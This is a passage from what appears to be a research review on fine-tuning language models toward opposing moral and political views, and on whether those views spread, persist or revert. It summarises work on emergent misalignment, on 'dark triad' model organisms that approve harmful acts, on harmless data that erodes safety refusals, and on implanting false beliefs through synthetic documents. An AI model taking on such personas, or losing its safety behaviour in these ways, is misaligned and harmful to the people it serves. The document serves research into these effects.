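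LoRA rank can have a similar effect, depending on how the software scales the add-on. Many implementations multiply it by a constant, alpha, divided by the rank. Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32 and found that the best learning rate hardly changed with rank. Brazilek and Dunn set alpha to twice the rank. With that setting, the best rate for one mathematics dataset in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512, under the standard Adam optimiser. A researcher who scaled alpha this way and gave a larger model a higher rank, but kept the same learning rate, would also make each training step change the model more, and might conclude that larger models learn faster.

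At a fixed rank, add-ons are proportionally smaller in wider models. At rank 32, the add-on to a square matrix is 3.1% of the matrix's size in a model 2,048 values wide, but 1.6% in one twice as wide. This probably matters little when the add-on has more capacity than it needs, since Zhang and colleagues found that a higher rank barely improved results. It could matter in the arm where the model's position has to shift furthest.

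Brazilek and Dunn attached the add-on only to the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Thinking Machines found that adapting only these layers leads to slower learning than adapting the other layers, even with little data and a similar number of trainable parameters. This choice may have slowed learning in both models, though not necessarily equally.

Whether a size effect appears can depend on the number of passes through the data. In Bowen and colleagues' test of political hostility, the estimated effect of size was 0.021 after one pass, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.40), and 0.040 after five passes (p = 0.02). The trend after one pass was significant only when Gemma 2 was excluded.

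Brazilek and Dunn trained for a single pass in batches of two, which took only 50 steps. LoRA has little effect at the start of training because one of its two matrices begins at zero. Thinking Machines therefore suggest a higher learning rate for runs of less than about 100 steps. If one model takes longer than another to get through this slow start, the two will be at different stages of learning when they are compared after 50 steps.

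Researchers often reduce the batch size to fit a larger model into memory, and this change is easy to overlook. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer one particular user in German. With a batch size of 128, 500 examples of this habit among 100,000 ordinary ones were enough, but 400 were not. This threshold appeared to depend on the batch size, so it is not a fixed property of the model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the best learning rate rises in proportion to batch size, so changing one without the other also changes how strongly training shifts the model.

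That study also found that several improved versions of LoRA had almost no advantage over the original once each had a well-chosen learning rate. A difference between model sizes might disappear in the same way. Researchers should therefore tune the rate separately at each size, using the balanced arm, because tuning on either main arm could favour that arm's side. They should also keep the numerical precision the same and score every copy after each pass. The ratio between arms is less sensitive to these choices than the number of examples is, but only if changing them strengthens or weakens the effect of training equally in both directions.

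## Does an instilled view spread consistently to related questions?

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of opinions can change a model's answers on subjects the training data never mention. In the closest available study, two opposed sets of opinions produced shifts of about the same average size, but the shift was less consistent for one set. This inconsistency may only reflect which opinions appear together in human text, though it is easy to mistake for resistance.

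### Five levels of generalisation

Suppose the passages in both arms discuss only pigs and cattle. Researchers can then test how far each view has spread at five levels.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Is it immoral to keep pigs for their meat? |
| New cases | Is it wrong to farm salmon? |
| The principle behind the view | Does an animal's ability to suffer give it a claim not to become food? |
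| Unrelated moral topics | May a doctor help a patient to die? |
| Choices in action | The model plans a conference dinner. Does it include meat? |

An instilled view can spread too far. If a model fine-tuned on text about pig farming also changes its answers about assisted dying, it has learned something other than an argument about farming.

Two arms can have the same average shift even if one spreads the view less consistently. Suppose the "wrong" arm moves by 1 on each of four new animals, while the "acceptable" arm moves by 2 on two of them and not at all on the others. Both arms average 1, but the standard deviation of the shift is 0 in the "wrong" arm and 1 in the "acceptable" arm. Dividing the standard deviation by the average shift allows a fair comparison even when one arm has moved further.

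An instilled view could spread less consistently than its opposite because the people who hold it agree less on related questions. People who think it is wrong to farm animals are a minority with fairly predictable views on leather, zoos and animal testing. People who think it is acceptable include nearly everyone else, and they disagree about all three. A model that has learned which views people tend to hold together would therefore extend the first view evenly and the second unevenly. A believer in convergence might instead say that the model with uneven answers has learned its training answers while the rest of its knowledge conflicts with them, but the pattern could arise without that conflict.

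### Rewordings and unseen dilemmas

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested how far a single changed judgment spreads. They made 1,200 edits to GPT2-XL, an older base model, each replacing a conventional judgment with an unusual one. For example, cheating on an exam came to illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". With LoRA, the model gave the new judgment every time on the original wording. It scored 0.86 out of 1 when the researchers reworded the action and 0.93 when they reworded the verb. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 0.63 on the original wording and less than 0.2 on either kind of rewording. The training method can therefore make a view look inconsistent, whatever the view's content.

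The edits hardly changed the model's judgments of similar actions. Ripa and Davies count this as a success because they wanted each edit to stay local. In the farming experiment, by contrast, a copy that learned a view about pigs but didn't extend it to salmon would have failed to generalise. Their measure may also miss some spread, because it records changes in the probability of particular words, and that probability is often low to begin with. Every edit replaced a conventional judgment with an unusual one, so the study can't compare this with edits in the opposite direction.

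*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) came closer to testing a principle. An and Du trained copies of the base model Qwen3-4B toward three ethical frameworks: utilitarian (produce the most good), deontological (meet your obligations) and virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would). Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had reasoned through 680 dilemmas from each perspective and chosen one of two actions. An and Du first used SFT on equal shares of all three frameworks to teach the answer format. They then used GRPO on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed, rewarding the target framework's choice and, to a lesser extent, its vocabulary. They tested the models on 50 unseen dilemmas, using a prompt that named no framework.

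The utilitarian copy's score for its own framework rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy started at 0.586 and never improved, which An and Du attribute to the model's existing lean toward virtue ethics. Such a lean could stall training because GRPO has little effect when nearly all the sampled answers earn the same reward.

The scores don't show that utilitarianism is easier to instil than deontology. Each copy's three scores must add up to 1. With three frameworks and two actions, at least two frameworks agree on every dilemma, so a copy that follows one framework perfectly will score lower if its choices often match another's. An and Du also reported each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, and the deontological copy's score peaked halfway through and then declined.

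In the evaluation data, the first option was the deontological choice about 75% of the time. Unless An and Du shuffled the options, a copy could have scored higher on deontology just by favouring the first option, much as Liu and colleagues' models partly learned which number to give.

### From stated values to verdicts and actions

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's values on a questionnaire also changes its moral verdicts and actions. They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values and fine-tuned three models to rate each statement's importance from 1 to 6. Each run lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's original ratings for the others. They also trained a control copy on only the original ratings.

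The researchers then tested the models on new statements and on real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, GPT-4o had predicted the verdicts of someone who cares a lot about the value and someone who cares little.

| Average over the values tested | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the target value's rating | 2.03 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
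| Change in other values' ratings | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gain toward the expected Reddit verdict | 2.9 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

All three models learned the ratings about equally well, but only Qwen3's verdicts changed much. Even that change is smaller than it looks, because the measure adds the fall in one verdict's probability to the rise in the other's. A gain of 11.4 points therefore means that only about six points of probability moved. Success on the questionnaire also did not predict success on the dilemmas. Falcon3 lowered its rating of personal security by 2.23, but its verdicts moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction. Qwen3 lowered its rating by only 1.32, and its verdicts moved 34.4 points in the intended direction.

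Some of the inconsistency came from how the test matched dilemmas to values. The training statements about interpersonal conformity concerned manners, such as saying please and smiling at strangers. The dilemmas that GPT-4o assigned to the same value were mostly about difficult relationships, and the models' verdicts on them barely changed or changed in the wrong direction. In the farming experiment, passages about slaughter might similarly fail to affect answers about zoos because the two subjects have less in common than the researchers assumed.

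Nie and colleagues tested the effect on actions with 134 text adventure games in which the model chooses what a character does. Training Qwen3 to rate power low and concern for others higher reduced its power-seeking by about 20% and the harm it did to other characters by 47%. Qwen3 had the most room to improve, since its control copy did nearly twice as much harm as a random player. Falcon3 hardly changed. A Llama copy trained to avoid moral violations committed slightly more of them than the control copy (91.7 against 88.5, where 100 is the average for random play).

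These results show that an instilled view can affect a model's actions, but researchers can't assume from the model's answers that it has. They don't show whether opposed views carry over equally well, because the single-value runs lowered values and never raised them.

### Unrelated topics

The study with the most closely matched opposing training sets is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). Liu and colleagues had tested questions that came from the same surveys as the training data but were not covered by it, and the effect of the training mixture levelled off on those questions. Graham and colleagues tested topics much further from the training data. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers, all in dry academic prose, to 200 economics questions on subjects such as the best tax base. They fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's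 GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked each copy about ten other areas, including criminal justice, medicine and education. GPT-4.1 also scored the responses from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

Both partisan copies moved in the expected direction in all ten areas, by about 0.2 on average. Everyday preferences about holidays and food shifted too, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so the shifts don't reflect general damage to the model.

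The right-trained copy was less consistent across areas. Its shift ranged from 0.13 on cultural taste to 0.32 on criminal justice, while the left-trained copy's ranged only from 0.15 to 0.23. It was also less consistent within each area. Graham and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals by resampling the questions, so a wider interval means that the shift varied more from question to question. The right-trained copy had the wider interval in every area, averaging about ±0.08 against ±0.04 for the left-trained copy. Its shift was therefore nearly twice as uneven, although both copies shifted by the same amount on average. With one training run per arm, we can't tell how much of this difference would recur.

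Graham and colleagues also tested how much of the spread they could produce without training. They used few-shot prompting, giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in a prompt and telling it to keep the same style and values on all topics.

| Average shift (negative is rightward) | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
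| Ten other areas | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

On economics, prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning for both sides. On other topics, prompting with the left-leaning examples still produced most of the effect of fine-tuning, but prompting with the right-leaning ones produced almost none. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples even moved the answers slightly to the left. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a quick way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will spread, but this works much better for the left-leaning examples than for the right-leaning ones. The original model may have associated free-market economics with no particular view of prisons, or its post-training may have held back right-leaning answers when only a prompt encouraged them.

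### Extreme answers and the balanced arm

Both partisan copies also became more likely to express extreme views. Graham and colleagues tested this with 85 prompts about extreme right-wing ideas and 85 about extreme left-wing ones, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Copy | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-trained | 0.28 | 0.31 |
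| Left-trained | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |

These scores don't measure ideology alone, because many of the prompts push for an extreme answer and a copy could score higher just by becoming more compliant. The right-trained copy's score rose as much on the left-wing prompts as on the right-wing ones, and the balanced copy matched it on the right-wing prompts. But in a later run on the right-wing prompts, with five answers to each instead of three, the right-trained copy was more extreme than the balanced one (0.40 against 0.29, after reversing that run's scale).

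The copies differed more clearly on eight neutral prompts, which only asked what the model thought of a group or topic. The right-trained copy gave extreme answers 28% of the time, the left-trained copy 1%, and the balanced copy and the original model never did. But the prompts were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, where right-wing extremism is most likely to show. A fair test would also have included topics that might reveal left-wing extremism, such as landlords and billionaires.

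The balanced copy scored to the right of the original model in all ten areas, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. A simpler possibility is that the copy drifted toward neutral, as the fading-push version of the null model predicts. On new economics questions, the original model scored 0.54 and the balanced copy 0.50, the exact midpoint. The academic style of the balanced answers may also contribute, since the drift shrank to less than 0.02 when the researchers rewrote them in a chatbot's usual tone.

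This drift makes it hard to say which view spread further. The two shifts are about equal when measured from the original model, but when measured from the balanced copy, the left-trained copy moved 0.25 and the right-trained copy 0.15. On a separate set of 1,506 public opinion questions, the right-trained copy moved 1.6 times as far as the left-trained copy relative to the original model, but the left-trained copy moved 1.5 times as far as the right-trained copy relative to the balanced one. A neutral arm would have been a better reference for both.

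Repeating the experiment on Google's Gemma-3 gave mixed results. The left-trained copy moved more on judged answers (0.087 versus 0.039), but the right-trained copy moved more on forced choices between two options (0.179 versus 0.069). Graham and colleagues tested Gemma-3 only at 12 billion parameters, so their work can't show whether spread changes with model size.

A larger asymmetry appeared when Graham and colleagues mixed the economics examples with an equal number of ordinary chatbot answers about programming and everyday tasks. The left-trained copy kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original model in all ten areas, while the right-trained copy kept about a tenth and differed significantly in only two. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean.

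Style could explain part of this, because rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's tone had already cut the right-leaning shift by more than a third but the left-leaning shift by only a sixth. Adding chatbot text may have had a similar effect. Either way, GPT-4.1 is a chat model, so its lean is not a pretraining prior.

### Opinions that come as a set

The clearest evidence that an instilled view spreads to opinions people tend to hold alongside it comes from training on musical taste. Graham and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on 100 questions about music, one to prefer country and the other to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop. On criminal justice, the country copy moved 0.30 to the right and the other moved 0.20 to the left. Liking country music gives no reason to favor a particular prison policy, so the model must have drawn on which tastes and opinions tend to occur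 together in people.

Another pair of copies shows how this can make one view spread inconsistently. One copy learned to answer questions about music as a classical snob and the other as someone who enjoys everything. On new music questions, the classical copy moved 0.16 to the right and the other moved 0.16 to the left, so neither view was harder to learn. In the ten unrelated areas, the second copy always moved left, but the classical copy moved right on personal relationships and cultural taste and left on the environment and non-Western politics. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor has no clear place on the political spectrum.

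The tone of training text alone can suggest a type of person. One training set contained 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the voice of a wellness magazine. On health questions, the copy trained on it moved 0.49 toward credulity on a scale from 0 to 1, while a copy trained on the same facts in scientific prose moved slightly the other way. Some links between topics may come only from a shared word. Copies trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road.

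These results resemble emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, which Graham and colleagues summarise, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks. The leading explanation is that the model adopts a whole persona. Training can more easily raise the probability of insecure code if the model takes on the character of someone who would write it, and such a character would also behave badly in other ways.

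Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested this idea by fine-tuning seven chat models on personality questionnaires, using about 140 items at most. "Dark" copies learned the answers of someone highly narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative, and "light" copies learned the opposite answers to the same items. On a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, the dark copies averaged about 3.7 and the light copies 1.9. The reported average before fine-tuning was 2.73, although the three subscale scores imply about 2.5. The dark copies moved further than the light ones from either starting figure, but they also had more room to move.

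The effects of training on dark traits carried over to moral dilemmas. Models trained on all three traits approved 44% of the time, up from 22%, of harmful acts that neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify. Training on narcissism alone also raised the models' scores for recognising other people's feelings. In the researchers' survey of 318 people, more narcissistic people also scored higher on this scale. If training had only made the models worse in general, we would not expect these scores to rise.

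### What a persona would do with two respectable views

The persona explanation predicts that each copy will adopt other opinions held by the people who typically write passages like those it was trained on. It doesn't predict emergent misalignment in either arm, because neither view of animal farming is a sign of bad character. But the economics experiment showed that training on respectable text can still produce disreputable opinions, so researchers should check the "wrong" arm for hostility toward farmers and the "acceptable" arm for indifference to cruelty.

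How evenly each view spreads should then depend on how distinctive its typical writer is. If a campaigner narrates the "wrong" passages and the "acceptable" ones have no identifiable narrator, the first set gives the model a much clearer character to imitate. Using the same range of voices in both arms (farmers, doctors and philosophers, for example) would reduce this difference but not remove it, because the model has already learned from pretraining which kinds of people hold each view.

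Questions that the argument's typical supporter would answer differently from the argument itself can help show whether a copy has learned a principle or a persona. An oyster has no brain, so an argument based on suffering gives little reason to avoid eating it, yet most vegans do. The same argument gives a reason to protect wild animals from predators, which many opponents of farming would reject. A copy that accepts eating oysters and favours protecting wild animals from predators has followed the argument. The "acceptable" arm needs similar questions. If its passages justify killing a pig for food on the grounds that it had a good life, the same reasoning applies to a well-kept dog, which few meat-eaters would agree to eat.

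## Do models return to their earlier views, and do larger ones return faster?

Fine-tuned models often lose part of a stance they were trained to take, but few experiments show them returning to their earlier one. The claim that larger models return faster rests mainly on one study of film reviews and safe answers, in which researchers used opposing data to push the models back toward their earlier behavior. No known study has tested the claim on a moral view.

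### Three kinds of reversion

A copy trained to say that farming animals is wrong could return to its earlier view after further training, either on something unrelated, such as programming exercises, or on passages arguing that farming is acceptable. It might also return with its weights unchanged, if researchers argue with it or ask it to think for longer.

Any model will move when trained on opposing passages, so a return under that training is informative only if the fine-tuned copy moves faster than we would expect from its current score. Unrelated training doesn't push toward either side, so movement back to the starting point is better evidence of a pull from pretraining, as long as the model hasn't just become worse at the test. A return with the weights unchanged would suggest that fine-tuning had hidden the earlier stance without removing it.

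### Training as compression

The best-known account of reversion is elasticity, which *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. If a model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for that token takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one eighth takes 3. Training lowers the average number of bits per token, so training a model on a text is equivalent to compressing it.

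Ji and colleagues then treat the model as a compressor of limited size that compresses several datasets at once. They represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens, and assume that a larger model captures the tree to a greater depth. The shared probabilities are an average over the datasets, weighted by size. The resulting code is therefore close to ideal for a very large dataset, but for a small one it mostly reflects the other datasets.

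Call the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller fine-tuning data D₂, and a still smaller set added afterwards D₃. If k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, the theorem states that as D₃ grows,

rate of change in fit to D₂ = Θ(k × rate of change in fit to D₁)

where Θ means "of the same order as". Ji and colleagues conclude that the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a million of fine-tuning, k would be a million.

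They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so stiffness multiplied by extension is equal for the two, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the distance between the model's probabilities and the dataset's corresponds to extension. The larger pretraining dataset is the stiffer spring, and the smaller fine-tuning dataset is the looser one, which stretches more.

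The theorem supports reversion less strongly than the analogy suggests, because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas fine-tuning comes after pretraining. A few hundred passages can change a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, so recent data must have far more influence than its share of the total.

The paper's theory also has a sign problem. The paper defines its measure of fit as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value should mean better compression. The proof concludes that the value rises for both datasets as D₃ grows, but the text describes this rise as a loss of fit. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiments are better evidence for elasticity than the theorem is.

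Even if the theorem is right, its prediction depends on the amount of data, not on moral content. Two mirrored arms of equal size have the same k, so the theorem predicts the same loss of fit in both. It also assumes that the datasets are independent, which rules out one arm being closer to the pretraining text than the other. Any asymmetry in reversion would have to come from the pretraining prior, which the theorem leaves out. The result doesn't include the number of parameters either, so the only evidence for the claim about size is experimental.

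### Is it easier to go back than forward?

The first experiment tests what Ji and colleagues call resistance, a model's tendency to keep its pretrained behaviour. They measure it by training loss instead of by the amount of data needed.

They fine-tuned a base model on one pass through a dataset and saved a checkpoint after each third. Each checkpoint then answered a set of held-out prompts. For each pair of checkpoints, they trained the earlier one on the later one's answers (forward) and the later one on the earlier one's answers (backward). With Llama2-7B and the Alpaca dataset, the loss was 0.1589 for backward training and 0.2018 for forward training. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

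This result has simpler explanations than a pull toward pretraining. The second checkpoint's training included everything that shaped the first one, so it had already been partly trained toward the first one's answers. Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the earlier checkpoints may have produced more predictable ones. Training each checkpoint on its own answers would have given a baseline for this difference. The backward runs also led only to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the base model.

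The gap between forward and backward loss also does not clearly grow with model size. It was smaller in Llama2-13B than in Llama2-7B in five of their nine comparisons.

### Rebound under opposing data

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested reversion, which they call rebound, by training models on opposing data. In one version, they fine-tuned copies of Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive IMDb film reviews, then trained each copy on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They gave the models the first few words of a review to continue and used a classifier to measure the share of positive continuations. The other version used safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

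Copies trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster when the negative training began. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound, because the model is far from its pretrained behaviour, and the slower decline to resistance, because the model is close to that behaviour again.

A model's score can fall quickly and then slowly without any pull toward pretraining. Suppose a model starts at a score of 0, fine-tuning raises it to +2, and researchers then train it on the other side's answers. With the null model's fading push, going from 0 to −2 takes almost three times as many examples as returning from +2 to 0. The fine-tuned model seems to spring back and then resist, even though pretraining only sets the starting score in this calculation.

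After negative training, the copies that had been trained on the largest number of positive reviews scored lower than the others, which is harder to explain with the null model. In that model, two copies with different scores would approach each other but never change places. Elasticity could explain the change in order, but so could familiarity with the task. A copy trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also learned how to write film reviews, so it has little left to learn from negative ones except the sentiment. Training every copy on the same total number of reviews, with different proportions of positive ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

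The experiment also needs the original model's score as a reference. If the decline levels off there, the model has returned to its earlier behaviour. If the score falls well below that level, the negative data has taught the model to be negative.

Work on safety behaviour suggests that fine-tuning can rarely be fully reversed. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that resistance differs between models and that repeated rounds of misaligning and realigning them leave residual effects. The closest result on political opinions comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that 40 opposing examples flipped slightly more answers in Republican copies than in Democratic ones.

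### Larger models and longer pretraining

To test the effect of size, Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. For both film reviews and safety, the larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. A later run with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed a fast stage followed by a slow one, but a single model tested separately adds little evidence for a trend.

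They also compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. More pretraining led to a faster initial fall, as it did in checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens. The theorem predicts this direction. It also predicts that k should rise by half between 2.0 and 3.0 trillion tokens, but the experiments don't test whether rebound changes in proportion.

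The trend with size could arise because larger models learn faster. They usually learn at least as much from each fine-tuning example as smaller models do, so they should also learn the negative reviews faster. A larger model would then seem to return more quickly even if its pretraining had no special influence on it.

In the most useful check, reported in the appendix, Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training the same three sizes of Qwen on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The fast and slow stages appeared again, and the effect again grew with size. Rebound is therefore not limited to models first trained to be positive. Either a pull toward an intermediate pretrained behaviour or faster learning in both directions could explain this result.

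Ji and colleagues report that the pattern appears in both directions, but they do not compare the speeds of the two returns. That comparison would have been more informative. If pretraining left the model leaning toward positive reviews, the copy trained on negative ones should return to its starting score faster. Ji and colleagues also swapped the sides only for film reviews, so the safety results, which are closer to moral behaviour, cover only one direction.

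Researchers could also control for learning speed. For each model size, they could count the opposing examples needed to bring a copy back to its starting score, then divide by the number needed to move it the same distance past that score. If this ratio fell as models grew, and all the models started from similar scores, that would suggest that larger models have a stronger pull toward their earlier stance.

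Ji and colleagues are also inconsistent about size. They say in the abstract that elasticity increases with model size, but in the limitations section they leave to future work "quantitatively analyzing whether elasticity intensifies as model parameters increase". The more cautious position fits the evidence better, since they tested only three sizes from one model family. They did, however, find the same trend when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO in the second stage, so it doesn't depend on a single training method.

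### Further training that takes no side

Reversion under neutral training is easiest to recognise when a study has two arms, which train copies of a model toward opposed positions. Suppose the model starts with a score of 0.5, and the arms move one copy to 1.5 and the other to −0.5. If neutral training then undoes half of each shift, the copies end at 1.0 and 0. If it lowers every score by 0.5, they end at 1.0 and −1.0. The first copy ends at 1.0 in both cases, so a study with one arm can't distinguish reversion from general drift. All the studies below have only one arm.

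*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct extension of elasticity to neutral data. The researchers asked which harmless examples most weaken a chat model's safety training. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, which are those that produce the largest adjustments to the model. Another contained examples with gradients near the median, and a third was random.

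They then measured how far each copy's output probabilities were from those of the base model and from those of the safety-trained model it started as. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Before this training, that share was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

| Model | Examples selected | Distance from base model | Distance from safety-trained model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
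|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both models, the copies that moved furthest from the safety-trained model also ended closest to the base model. Elasticity explains this better than random damage does. But the examples with the largest gradients were mainly tasks with short answers, such as classification, and the chat models had learned to write long ones. Learning to answer briefly could bring a copy's probabilities closer to the base model's without any pull from pretraining. The safety results show that training on harmless data can erode trained behaviour. They apply to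 moral views only by analogy, because refusing harmful requests is a habit added in post-training.

Two related studies come closer because they tested compassion for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two ways of instilling it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. At each stage, they scored the copies on ANIMA, a test in which another language model judges whether answers to practical questions take animals' interests into account.

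| Unrelated instruction examples | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was no longer significant after 5,000 examples, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh take as a sign that the instilled value had limited durability. The document copy's 29-point loss over the first 2,500 examples supports this, but the results from the next 2,500 don't. Both copies improved over that period, and the gap closed only because the question-and-answer copy improved more. Ordinary instruction training can raise ANIMA scores by itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that it raised an untouched base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

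A copy with no animal training is therefore the right comparison. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare copy scored 55.7% and the urban-density copy 44.8%. The 11-point difference estimates the effect of the animal documents better than the 55.7% score alone.

The follow-up study, *Helpfulness Hurts*, by Juliana Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, tested whether the subject of the neutral data matters. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 animal-compassion documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general instructions from Dolly and another on 5,000 programming exercises. On ANIMA's English questions, the starting model scored 60.2%, the copy trained on general instructions scored 35.7% and the copy trained on programming exercises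 scored 65.2%. The copy trained on general instructions also scored lower than the starting model on questions in other languages, although all the further training was in English.

Two details suggest that helpfulness training did broader damage, although the result looks like reversion. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model limits its moral concern to things that could plausibly be sentient. The score on these fell from 56% to 22% after training on general instructions, but losing compassion for animals should not by itself have made them harder. The same copy also scored 46.4% on a separate English test of moral reasoning, compared with 58.0% for the starting model. The 25.5-point difference reported for that test is between this copy and the programming copy, which improved to 71.9%.

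The style of the answers may also explain some of the loss. When asked how to manage wild horses on a farm, the copy trained on general instructions gave a short answer about culling, permits and costs, and scored 0%. The programming copy also described culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it discussed the ethics and the alternatives, and scored 100%. ANIMA rewards answers for raising considerations, so training a model to write briefly could lower its score without changing its verdict. Bach and colleagues also found that short-answer tasks in Dolly did the most harm to safety training. A stance score based on fixed answers would be less sensitive to answer style.

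Programming data didn't preserve compassion under every method. With GRPO and only 1,500 examples, the programming copy fell to 30.3% and the helpfulness copy to 15.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found the reverse, that reinforcement learning left compassion scores largely intact while supervised fine-tuning lowered them sharply. The helpfulness runs in both studies used the same model to score answers for reward but different training prompts, so the method alone doesn't determine how much of an instilled value remains.

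Other values have proved more durable. Bhatia and colleagues found that the stances set by supervised fine-tuning mostly persisted through standard preference training. Both animal-compassion studies used only 8-billion-parameter models, so they can't show whether larger models revert faster under neutral training.

### Reasoning and argument with the weights unchanged

Most tests of the third kind of reversion concern false facts. One advantage is that we know what the model should return to. If reasoning restores what a model learned in pretraining, it should have a good chance of doing so when the instilled belief is plainly wrong.

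Slocum and colleagues tested this on models trained on synthetic documents supporting a false claim. They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Most of the false beliefs persisted in both tests. In the debates, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. Models that received the false claim only in a prompt often abandoned it.

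Longer reasoning did almost nothing to return models to what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. One copy was trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F. Its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still concluded that 450°F was right. Once a model reached an answer early in its reasoning, the answer rarely changed. However, the synthetic documents used to implant the facts also gave the models supporting details to reason from.

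Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The form of the question determined which belief appeared. In the farming experiment, a copy might similarly defend animal farming when asked for its view but condemn the same argument when asked to find its flaws. Testing only one form of question could make the instilled stance look more permanent or more superficial than it is.

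In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make prompted beliefs as durable as trained ones. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in a special tag before the text. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated a new false fact placed in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

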